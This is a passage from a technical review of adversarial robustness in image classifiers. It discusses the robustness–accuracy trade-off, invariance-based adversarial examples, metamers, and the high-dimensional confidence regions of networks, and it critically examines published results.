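Training the same WideResNet-70-16 with extra photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. A larger network helped when there were extra photographs but hardly at all without them. However, network size increased about seven times with the extra photographs and only about 1.4 times without them, so the table does not prove that size helps only when data are plentiful.

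Synthetic images have a similar effect. A 2024 method reached 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy without them. With 20 million of them, it reached 92.2% and 67.7%, although the network was slightly smaller. Gains in both are hard to explain if the two goals are in fixed conflict. They fit better with the view that much of the accuracy lost in early experiments was due to too little data.

Bunzel's yearly averages show a less regular pattern. On ImageNet, the gap between the average robust network and the best ordinary one fell from 30.0 points in 2020 to 13.7 in 2024. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 14.9 points in 2020 to 6.3 in 2023, then rose to 8.1 in 2024. These averages depend on which networks people submitted each year, and they do not separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

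The results support the claim that the loss of clean accuracy from robust training shrinks with scale, mainly because of more data, on CIFAR-10 and probably on ImageNet. They do not show that the loss disappears. The best robust CIFAR-10 network was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images and is about one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary network trained on 50,000 real ones. RobustBench lists no ordinary network of the same size trained on the same synthetic images. Such a network might well be more accurate than either, which would make the remaining loss larger than one point.

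## Inputs whose meaning changes while the network's answer does not

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label, even if the perturbation has changed what the picture shows. A network can therefore raise its score by ignoring changes that would lead a person to label the picture differently. Invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the correct label changes but the network's answer does not, reveal this failure. They are also relevant to the common view that good networks discard unnecessary information, because a network may discard information it needs as well.

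### Combining the scores of one picture with the rest of another

Jacobsen and colleagues looked for such examples using an invertible network $F$, whose output retains all the information in the input, including what the classification does not use. They started from the design of i-RevNet, whose hidden layers lose no information, and removed the final projection onto the class scores. For a picture the size of the frog's, the output $z = F(x)$ has 3,072 numbers. Ten of them are the class scores, $z_s$, and the other 3,062, $z_n$, do not affect the classification. On ImageNet the network performed reasonably well, with an error of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for an 18-layer ResNet and 24.7% for a 50-layer one.

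The attack takes the scores of one picture, $x_1$, and the unused variables of another, $x_2$, and runs the network backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\; z_n(x_2)\big).$$

The network gives $x^*$ exactly the same scores as $x_1$, including all 1,000 class probabilities on ImageNet. Yet on both MNIST and ImageNet, $x^*$ looked like $x_2$, an image of another class, sometimes with coloured artefacts. If the scores captured everything that distinguishes the classes, and the unused variables captured only style, $x^*$ would have shown the object from $x_1$ in the style of $x_2$. Jacobsen and colleagues did not ask people to label these pictures, so the evidence is the samples they published.

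Different pictures can be expected to have equal scores, since 1,000 scores cannot determine a much larger number of pixel values. However, the MNIST network's unused variables, $z_n$, evidently contained enough information to identify nearly every digit. A new classifier trained only on $z_n$ had a test error of 0.34%, slightly below the 0.39% of the network's own scores.

### Spheres, and two routes to the same mistake

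A network can classify every test point correctly and still give the same answer when an input's true class changes. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with an artificial task, in which the classifier has to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or of radius 10. An invertible network trained on 500,000 points classified all of another 100,000 correctly, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer.

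A classifier could ignore the last coordinate and answer "outer" whenever the other 99 give a length above 5.5. For a random point on the outer sphere, that length is about 9.95, and the chance that it falls below 5.5 is less than one in $10^{25}$, so no practical test set would reveal the flaw. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by raising its last coordinate to about 9.95, and the classifier will still answer "inner".

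In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) tested a similar classifier with both sensitivity-based and invariance-based attacks. The classifier had to separate spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, but it ignored ten of those dimensions. Points on the outer sphere had only sensitivity-based adversarial examples. Shrinking the coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarging the other ten keeps a point on the outer sphere but changes the classifier's answer. Points on the inner sphere had only invariance-based adversarial examples, so a test that used one kind of attack would have found none on one of the two spheres.

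Both attacks end at points on the outer sphere that the classifier classifies as "inner". Without a limit on the size of the change, an invariance-based example is therefore also a sensitivity-based example with a different starting point. Jacobsen and colleagues attacked a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet to show that the problem is not peculiar to invertible networks. They adjusted a picture's pixels over 3,000 gradient steps until the network's 1,000 scores for it nearly matched those for a picture from another class. The attack succeeded, but the result is also an ordinary adversarial example relative to the picture it started from. It confirms that the ResNet gives nearly the same scores to very different pictures, but does not show that excessive invariance is a separate problem from excessive sensitivity.

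### Why cross-entropy leaves label information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the failure to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Because the network is invertible, its two groups of output variables together hold all the information that the picture has about the label:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n).$$

Minimising cross-entropy increases only $I(y;z_s)$, the label information in the scores. Suppose that every MNIST image has one marked pixel whose position gives the digit's class. The shape and the pixel each provide all 3.3 bits of information about the label. A network that reads only the pixel already has $I(y;z_s) = 3.3$, so minimising the loss does not push it to use the shape as well. If the pixel is removed, the scores contain no information about the digit, even though a person would hardly notice the change.

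The information bottleneck would not prevent this either, because its objective has the same value whether a representation derives the class from the pixel or from the shape.

The proposed remedy, called independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier $q$ that tries to predict the label from the unused variables:

$$\min_F \max_q \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid z_s) + \log q(y \mid z_n)\big].$$

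The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second classifier is trained to increase the second term, while the network is trained to decrease it by removing label information from $z_n$. An invertible network cannot destroy that information, so it has to move into the scores. In practice, a further term encourages $z_s$ and $z_n$ to be independent and makes training more stable.

A theorem describes what happens when an attacker changes the distribution of pictures. It has three assumptions:

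- Training has removed all label information from $z_n$.
- The attack does not put any back.
- Knowing $z_n$ does not make the scores more informative about the label.

The second form of the equation then gives $I(y;x) = I(y;z_s \mid z_n) \le I(y;z_s)$ for the attacked pictures, so the scores hold all the label information that these pictures still contain. The published theorem makes the stronger claim that the scores hold as much label information as the original pictures did, but its proof does not establish this. If an attack paired labels with pictures at random, all three assumptions would hold, but no label information would be left. The theorem also does not guarantee correct answers, because it concerns only information. If an attack swapped the labels of frogs and birds, the scores would still determine the label, but the network would get every frog and bird wrong.

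The first assumption did not hold in the experiments. On MNIST, the new loss left the test error almost unchanged, at 0.38%, and raised the error of a classifier trained on the unused variables from 0.34% to 27.7%. Random guessing would give an error of 90%. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the unused variables must still have held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of label information, although Jacobsen and colleagues take the higher error as a sign that most of it had gone. Even so, in the published samples, an attack that replaced the unused variables changed a digit's style but no longer its class.

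The marked-pixel example is one of two tests in which a shortcut identifies the class during training but not afterwards. In the other, each class has its own background texture in the training pictures, but the test pictures combine digits and textures at random.

| Network and loss | Error with marked pixel removed | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
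| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper gets its headline improvement of up to 38% by comparing the last row with the ResNet, so part of the improvement comes from the architecture. Within the same architecture, the error fell by 22 and 14 points. This is good evidence that the loss makes a network use more of the available features, but the network still misread a third of the digits after a single pixel was removed. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss only on MNIST and these variants of it.

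### When the norm does not match human judgement

Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change to $\varepsilon$, which lets them ask whether training for robustness itself creates excessive invariance. Without a limit, any ordinary digit that the network misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for every 8.

The argument depends on $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the size of the smallest change to a picture $x$ that alters its correct label. Pixel norms rank changes differently from people, so some changes larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ are harmless. A network that is robust only to changes below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may still be fooled by these. Raising the limit enough to include them forces the network to ignore a change that does alter the correct label. In one ImageNet example, a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise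 of the same length is imperceptible. A network robust to every change of this length would still label the pineapple a goldfinch.

The argument is weaker for small budgets, which allow an error but don't force one as large budgets do. A classifier that always agreed with people would meet the robustness requirement at any budget below the smallest $\varepsilon^*(x)$. The argument therefore shows that robustness in a norm is an inadequate goal, not that every network must be either too sensitive or too invariant. In a linear map, for example, the largest singular value determines the response to the worst perturbation, and the smallest determines the response to the perturbation that affects the output least. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) note that either can change without the other.

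That paper also gives a simple example of excessive invariance caused by too large a perturbation budget. Rounding inputs did no harm in the artificial model of Schmidt and colleagues, where small changes never affected the correct label. But if someone turns an MNIST 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes just below the rounding threshold, rounding removes the strokes and the classifier receives the same input as before.

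### Digits that people relabel and networks do not

To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues needed to alter digits, within a fixed limit on the size of the change, so that people would read them as different digits. Their procedure doesn't use any network's answers. It compares a test digit with training digits of other classes, each slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized. For the $\ell_0$ norm, it finds the closest match, groups the pixels that differ strongly into clusters, and copies only some of the clusters. It then uses an image generator's likelihood score to pick the most convincing result. The successful examples change 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it moves every pixel as far towards a suitable target digit as the limit allows. One member of the team also edited 50 test digits by hand.

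Forty people then classified 100 digits each, and half of the digits were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Allowed change | Label changed, automated | Label changed, hand-made |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 55% | – |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The $\ell_0$ figure of 55 may be a little too high. The paper also counts 34 digits that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which brings the total to 107 out of 100. The text of the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 changed labels for the same attack, which would bring the total to 100, although its table also has 55%. The higher figure may count every digit whose most common label changed, whether or not 70% agreed.

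Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often several networks gave the relabelled digits the same new label that people had. Each network agreed with people on 99% of unmodified digits.

| Network | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
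| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| $\ell_0$ Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_2$ budget 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

(ABS, short for analysis by synthesis, and $\ell_0$ Sparse are other defences. An asterisk marks changes outside the norm or budget that the defence was designed for.)

Every robust network matched people's labels less often than the undefended one. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4 by the usual measure, but it recognised only 8% of the digits that had changed class within that budget. The comparison has weaknesses. The column for a budget of 0.3 covers only about 21 digits, so the undefended network's 33% is only seven digits. The $\ell_0$ column also depends on the choice of baseline. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended network matched people's labels on only 54% of the $\ell_0$ examples, a lower share than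 for two of the robust networks. The ranking also does not follow robustness exactly, since the network trained with an $\ell_2$ budget is both less robust to $\ell_0$ attacks than Binary-ABS and less likely to match people's labels.

A more controlled experiment varied only the training budget within one architecture. As the $\ell_\infty$ budget rose from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed less often with people on the relabelled digits, and even budgets below 0.1 gave lower agreement than no defence. The excessive invariance also extended to larger perturbations than the robustness did. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of 6% at 0.3, but was already worse than an undefended network at detecting class changes of that size. This is the study's best evidence that robust training causes excessive invariance, at least for digits.

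### A certificate that guarantees the wrong answer

Proofs of robustness have the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automated examples at that budget, which included some that people also still gave the original label. Its labels matched people's on 63% of these examples (60% in the paper's introduction) and on only 12% of the 50 hand-made ones.

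These two figures mostly reflect how often the attacks changed the label people gave, which was 37% of the time for the automated examples and 88% for the hand-made ones. A network that never changed its answer would therefore agree with people on 63% and 12%. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even for digits whose correct label has changed.

### Overly robust features

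This invariance doesn't reduce ordinary test accuracy because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, the digits that would expose it are missing from the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so a half-grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 hardly ever occurs. Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.737 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm between the closest MNIST training digits of different classes, but a change of 0.3 or 0.4 is often enough to change the class for people. The distance between classes in a dataset can therefore be much larger than the changes a network should be robust to.

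A network also needs features that make it this robust on new test digits. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. They predict the dataset's label even after large perturbations, but people don't use them to decide the class. On MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is fairly predictive of the digit 8, and remains so after changes of 0.4 per pixel. These features are the counterpart of the fragile but useful ones that Ilyas and colleagues described.

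An artificial task makes the idea precise. The correct label is the sign of a feature $x_1 = \pm\tfrac12$. A second feature, $x_2 = \pm 1$, agrees with it with probability $(1 + 1/k)/2$, and many weak features each reveal a little. In the wider world $k$ is large, say 100, and $x_2$ agrees with the label only 50.5% of the time. Collecting a tidy dataset removes unusual cases and lowers $k$ to, say, 1.1, which raises the agreement to 95%. If a few labels in the dataset are also wrong, two results follow:

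- The classifier with the best clean accuracy nearly always gives the correct label, but tiny coordinated changes to the weak features can defeat it, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.
- A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is about 95% accurate on the dataset even if an attacker may change each feature by 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ and with it the correct label, and the classifier does not notice.

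Using only $x_1$ is a better solution to the task, because it always gives the correct label and resists every change below 0.5. Training with a budget of 0.99 rules this solution out and favours $x_2$ instead, because the attacker can then reverse $x_1$. So the excessive invariance comes from combining an unrepresentative dataset with too large a budget.

Data augmentation can help when the irrelevant features are known. Randomising $x_2$ and the weak features in the training data leaves only $x_1$ to learn from. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts the digit slightly and then changes its pixel values. This made robustness at large budgets harder to achieve, which is a good sign because such robustness requires excessive invariance. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits, but those trained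 with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. Invariance to true nuisances thus reduces invariance to changes that matter, presumably because it makes dataset-specific shortcuts less useful.

### From digits to photographs

The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 correspond to about 77/255 and 102/255, roughly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks were robust to such large changes. They expect the same trade-off in photographs, and cite work in which an $\ell_\infty$ change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain and changes of 25/255 reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. Some defences were designed to be robust to changes of 32/255, which is probably too large a budget.

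The mismatch already appears at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures, classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four recognised its original class, or if one person recognised it with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280 pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object.

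The benchmark therefore counts as errors about 280 answers that most of the people also gave. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. This supports the claim that 8/255 is too large a budget for some pictures, but the study does not count invariance-based examples. Those would be among the 7,371 attacked pictures on which the network kept its original answer, and nobody checked whether people still agreed with those answers.

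Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, searched for excessive invariance in photographs directly, with a method that works on any differentiable network. It starts from a source picture, say of a goose, and moves step by step towards a target picture, say of a terrier. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss for "goose" and $\Delta$ is the difference between the target and the current picture, each step moves along

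$$\Delta - \frac{\Delta \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\, g,$$

which removes the part of the movement that would change the loss. A small correction then restores any lost confidence. Since each step rules out only one direction among many thousands, the path can end very close to the terrier while the network remains confident that it sees a goose.

They tried this on about 1,000 ImageNet pictures with five targets each. For an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, the largest difference in any pixel value between the final picture and its target averaged 0.046 (about 12/255), so the final picture is also an ordinary adversarial example for the terrier. The newer finding is that the network remains confident in the source's class along the straight line from the source to the final picture, with an average confidence of 0.96. With ordinary targeted attacks, confidence falls to nearly zero between the attacked picture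 and a real picture of the class the network assigns to it. The misclassified terrier thus belongs to a large connected region of "goose" pictures rather than an isolated pocket.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured confidence in the source class over triangles whose corners are the source picture and two of the final pictures.

| Network | Confidence on source | Average over triangle |
|---|---|---|
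| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Adversarial training clearly enlarged the ResNet's region of high confidence. For DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, the average fell, and the final pictures contained visible traces of the source. For photographs, the evidence that robust training increases invariance is therefore mixed. It is also indirect, because most points in a triangle are blends of three pictures and have no obvious correct label. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared pictures with distance measures and by eye, but did not study how people label them.

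Robust training can also have the opposite effect on a network's internal scores. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to construct pictures that look different to people but have nearly the same scores in a robust network. This is consistent with the MNIST results, because two pictures can have clearly different scores and still share the same top class, and because Engstrom and colleagues did not limit how much a picture could change.

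Similar tests are possible for text, where one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to change the meaning of documents with as few edits as possible. Comparing a language model's answers on the original and edited documents could show whether its answers change with the meaning. The results for digits and photographs cannot be used to predict the outcome, because pixel norms have no direct equivalent for words.

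### Training against both failures

Jacobsen and colleagues did not report how well their independence loss protects against small perturbations. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues measured both failures in one small convolutional network on MNIST. They generated 500 invariance-based examples with the procedure of Tramèr and colleagues, asked ten people to label them, and added them to the training data. They tested the network on 100 PGD examples with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and on hand-made invariance-based examples.

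| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on sensitivity-based examples | Accuracy on invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based with original labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

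When digits altered to look like something else kept their original labels, the network learned to ignore the change, and its accuracy on invariance-based examples fell to 28%. Accuracy rose with human labels, but training on these examples after adversarial training removed much of the network's protection against small perturbations. Training on both kinds of example together worked best overall.

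The network trained on both kinds of example is still less robust to small perturbations than the adversarially trained one, and worse on invariance-based examples than the ordinary one. Rauter and colleagues calculate that it has the highest combined accuracy if between 43% and 90% of the attacks are invariance-based. Below 43%, adversarial training alone does better. Training was also unstable. The network scored 87% and 76% on the two kinds of example after 923 steps, better than at the end, but choosing that stopping point by its test scores would overstate how well the method works. With so few test examples and only one simple dataset, the experiment shows that a network can be moderately good at both, but not how far the conflict between them can be reduced.

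## Comparisons of what networks and people treat as the same

Altered digits test whether a network detects particular changes that matter to people. Researchers can run a more general test, without choosing the change in advance, by using an optimiser to find inputs that the network treats as equivalent to a given photograph or sound. They then ask people what they see or hear in those inputs. If the network has discarded only what people also ignore, people should still recognise the original.

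### Inputs that match inside the network

In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. A model metamer is an input that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* used model metamers in 2019, and *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a wide range of vision and hearing networks.

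To make a metamer of the frog photograph, Feather and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the activations at the chosen stage match the photograph's. Each later stage depends only on the stages before it, so the later stages match too, including the final answer. Unlike the search for an invariance-based adversarial example, this procedure does not push the image to look like something else. They keep a metamer only if its activations match the original's far more closely than those of random pairs of training examples match each other, and if the network gives it the same label as the original.

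People sorted metamers from ten ImageNet networks into 16 categories. Metamers of early stages looked almost like the original photographs. People recognised fewer metamers at each later stage, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the photographs. The result was the same for two networks that recognise spoken words, when listeners had to pick the right word out of 793.

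Feather and colleagues tested four networks trained without labels, which had learned to give similar representations to different crops of the same picture. Metamers from the late layers of these networks were also unrecognisable to people. Training networks on pictures with altered textures makes them rely more on shape, as people do, but this did not help either.

These results are good evidence of excessive invariance in accurate networks, but weak evidence about how well those networks generalise. A search that starts from noise tends to find a noise-like match if one exists, but test photographs do not look like noise. Across 26 vision networks, the recognisability of final-stage metamers did not correlate significantly with accuracy on two collections of corrupted or otherwise unusual pictures (−0.16 and −0.17). Having recognisable metamers is also weak evidence that a network generalises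 well, since a network that merely copied its input would have them too.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues tested whether vision networks recognise each other's metamers, as they should if the metamers that people can't recognise reflect something all good classifiers must discard. The networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary 50-layer ResNet and from networks trained without labels. They did much better on metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers.

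Each ordinary network therefore seems to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. The task cannot require this, because other networks perform the same task without it. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiar invariances. It cannot have simply replaced them with new ones, because other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often than those of ordinary networks.

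People might also have individual blind spots of this kind. Nobody can compute human metamers in the same way, because the method needs all the activations and their gradients. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses feedback from human observers instead. Feather and colleagues argue that such blind spots are avoidable, since several changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks.

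### Recognisable metamers and robustness

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in all five vision networks tested, but training on random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, late-stage metamers from every network remained harder for people to recognise than natural images.

The degree of robustness does not seem to explain the improvement. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across the 26 vision networks, but mostly because the adversarially trained ones scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet also had similar robustness, but people recognised one network's metamers far more often, mainly at intermediate stages. That network blurred its activations before reducing their resolution, while the other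 began with filters modelled on the visual cortex.

This is possible because robustness and human-like invariance are different requirements. A robust network must label as "frog" every picture that people cannot tell apart from the frog photograph, but it may also give that label to other pictures, including noise. The metamer test checks for these extra pictures.

### Matching the features of a robust network

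Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, had already found that robust training makes matching pictures look more alike. They took the activations $R(x)$ of a network's penultimate layer, which the last layer turns into class scores. Starting from one photograph $x_1$, they changed its pixels to match the activations of another, $x_2$:

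$$\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, the activations matched closely even though the picture still looked like $x_1$. With an adversarially trained one, the result resembled $x_2$ regardless of the starting picture. Later reconstructions by Terzi and colleagues were similar.

Robustness to small changes does not by itself explain this. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of $\delta$, the robust network's activations came close to the target only after a change much larger than its training budget, while the ordinary network's did so with the image still close to $x_1$. However, the evidence that the pictures look alike consists of published examples. The later experiments with people confirm the improvement but also show that robust networks' late-stage metamers are not fully recognisable.

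The finding is compatible with the excessive invariance that robust networks showed on relabelled digits, because that invariance was in their final classifications. Suppose the penultimate layer has two activations, a score for "frog" and a score for "bird". A photograph of a frog gives 5 and 0. Someone alters it so that people now see a bird, and the activations become 5 and 4. The representation has clearly changed, so a search that matches both activations would never confuse the two pictures. But the network still classifies the altered picture as a frog, because 5 is larger than 4.

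### Changing a picture as far as possible

A metamer has to match every activation at a stage, so it covers only a small part of what a network ignores. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched instead for the most extreme changes that leave a single class score roughly intact. Let $s$ be the score for the correct class, $x_0$ the original photograph, and $\Phi_k$ the representation at stage $k$. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, pursues two aims together:

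$$\max_x \|\Phi_k(x) - \Phi_k(x_0)\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_x |s(x) - s(x_0)|.$$

An evolutionary algorithm, which uses no gradients, tries 50 settings of an image generator at a time, measures how well the pictures they produce meet the two aims, and bases the next settings on the best ones. The search favours pictures that no other candidate beats on both aims.

The changes the search finds depend on the stage at which it maximises distance. When it maximised distance in pixel values, it mainly altered brightness and contrast. At a middle layer it mainly altered texture and colour, and at a late layer it mainly altered the pose or the number of objects. The final pictures were about twice as far from the original in pixel space as two ImageNet photographs of the same class usually are from each other.

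Twenty-five people saw such pictures for a twentieth of a second each and chose among 12 categories. They recognised pictures made with the robust network more often than those made with the ordinary one. Recognition fell as the search moved from pixels to deeper layers of the robust network, but the ordinary network's late-layer pictures were its easiest to recognise, so the gap between the two networks narrowed.

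Tausani and colleagues also tested other networks on the pictures and compared the pictures with metamers of the same photographs. The table gives the average accuracy of six robust networks.

| Pictures made with | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers, ordinary ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |
| Metamers, robust ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze, ordinary ResNet-50 | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
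| Stretch-and-Squeeze, robust ResNet-50 | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

With six ordinary networks as observers, the robust network lost its advantage at the late layer. The observers recognised 72.1% of the robust network's Stretch-and-Squeeze pictures and 77.9% of the ordinary network's.

The 12.1% for late-layer metamers needs some caution, because the metamers may have been poor matches. Their late-layer activations were an average distance of 357 from the originals', hardly less than the 385 between two photographs of the same class. Stretch-and-Squeeze can only find invariances among fairly natural-looking pictures, because its image generator learned from natural pictures and rarely produces noise. This may be why its late-layer pictures for the ordinary network are so much easier to recognise than that network's metamers.

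The robust network in these experiments was trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. For a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, recognition by other $\ell_\infty$-robust networks stayed high or rose with depth. Tausani and colleagues conclude that $\ell_2$ adversarial training does not make high-level invariances easier to interpret. This is a fair description of the narrowing gap, but it does not apply to adversarial training in general.

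### The region that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the size of these regions explains why adversarial examples exist. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it with confidence above a threshold $p_0$:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}.$$

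For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072 and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. (*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) had already examined the effective dimension of such high-confidence regions.)

To draw a sample, Salvatore and colleagues start with uniform random noise and change the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the network's confidence in the class, keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the confidence passes the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times and compute the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions. The participation ratio is then

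$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary equally in all directions, it is $D$.

| Network | Pixel values $D$ | Ratio for the network's samples | Ratio for natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
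| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP measures how well a picture matches a caption, so its region is the set of pictures whose similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a cat" is at least 0.6. A caption of random letters gave almost the same ratio as a meaningful one.

A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, also differed greatly. It was at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. This method underestimates high dimensions, so the true difference on this measure is probably larger.

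Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the network must confidently assign exponentially more inputs to "frog" than people would. This would link excessive invariance to excessive sensitivity. The network is too invariant because it labels an enormous range of pictures without frogs as "frog". The regions for "bird", "ship" and every other class are just as large, so one of them lies close to any photograph of a frog, which makes the network too sensitive as well.

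### The distance to another class

To make the argument about distance precise, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with a filled ellipsoid of dimension $d$, centred on a random point. If $R$ is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance from another random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2.$$

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the squared difference between two independent values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. The second term is the remaining distance if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions.

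For $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance is about 500 when $d$ is small. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, it fell to about 50 at full dimension. The formula gives about 11 there because it approximates the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, which is four times the largest $\ell_2$ length that the usual budget of 8/255 allows. The model therefore explains why a region of high dimension is closer than one of low dimension, but not why the distance is so small in real networks.

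Tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench supported two predictions. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, although they had not been trained for this. The ratio was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Searches that started from random noise also had to move further when the ratio was lower. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest ratios and about 600 for the lowest. Searches that started from photographs gave slightly shorter distances but a similar ordering of networks. The same relationships held on ImageNet.

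Samples from most networks looked like noise. Only the more robust networks produced recognisable animals, and only for a few classes. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer samples were recognisable, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, no class gave recognisable samples, and the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation among the samples overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than expected by chance.

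### What the measured dimension means

In the strict mathematical sense, all these regions have the same dimension. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if it is above 0.9 for some picture, it is also above 0.9 for all sufficiently similar pictures. The region therefore contains a small ball of full dimension, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, whether or not the network is robust. The set of pictures that people would call a frog also has full dimension, because people would not notice if every pixel value in a frog photograph changed slightly.

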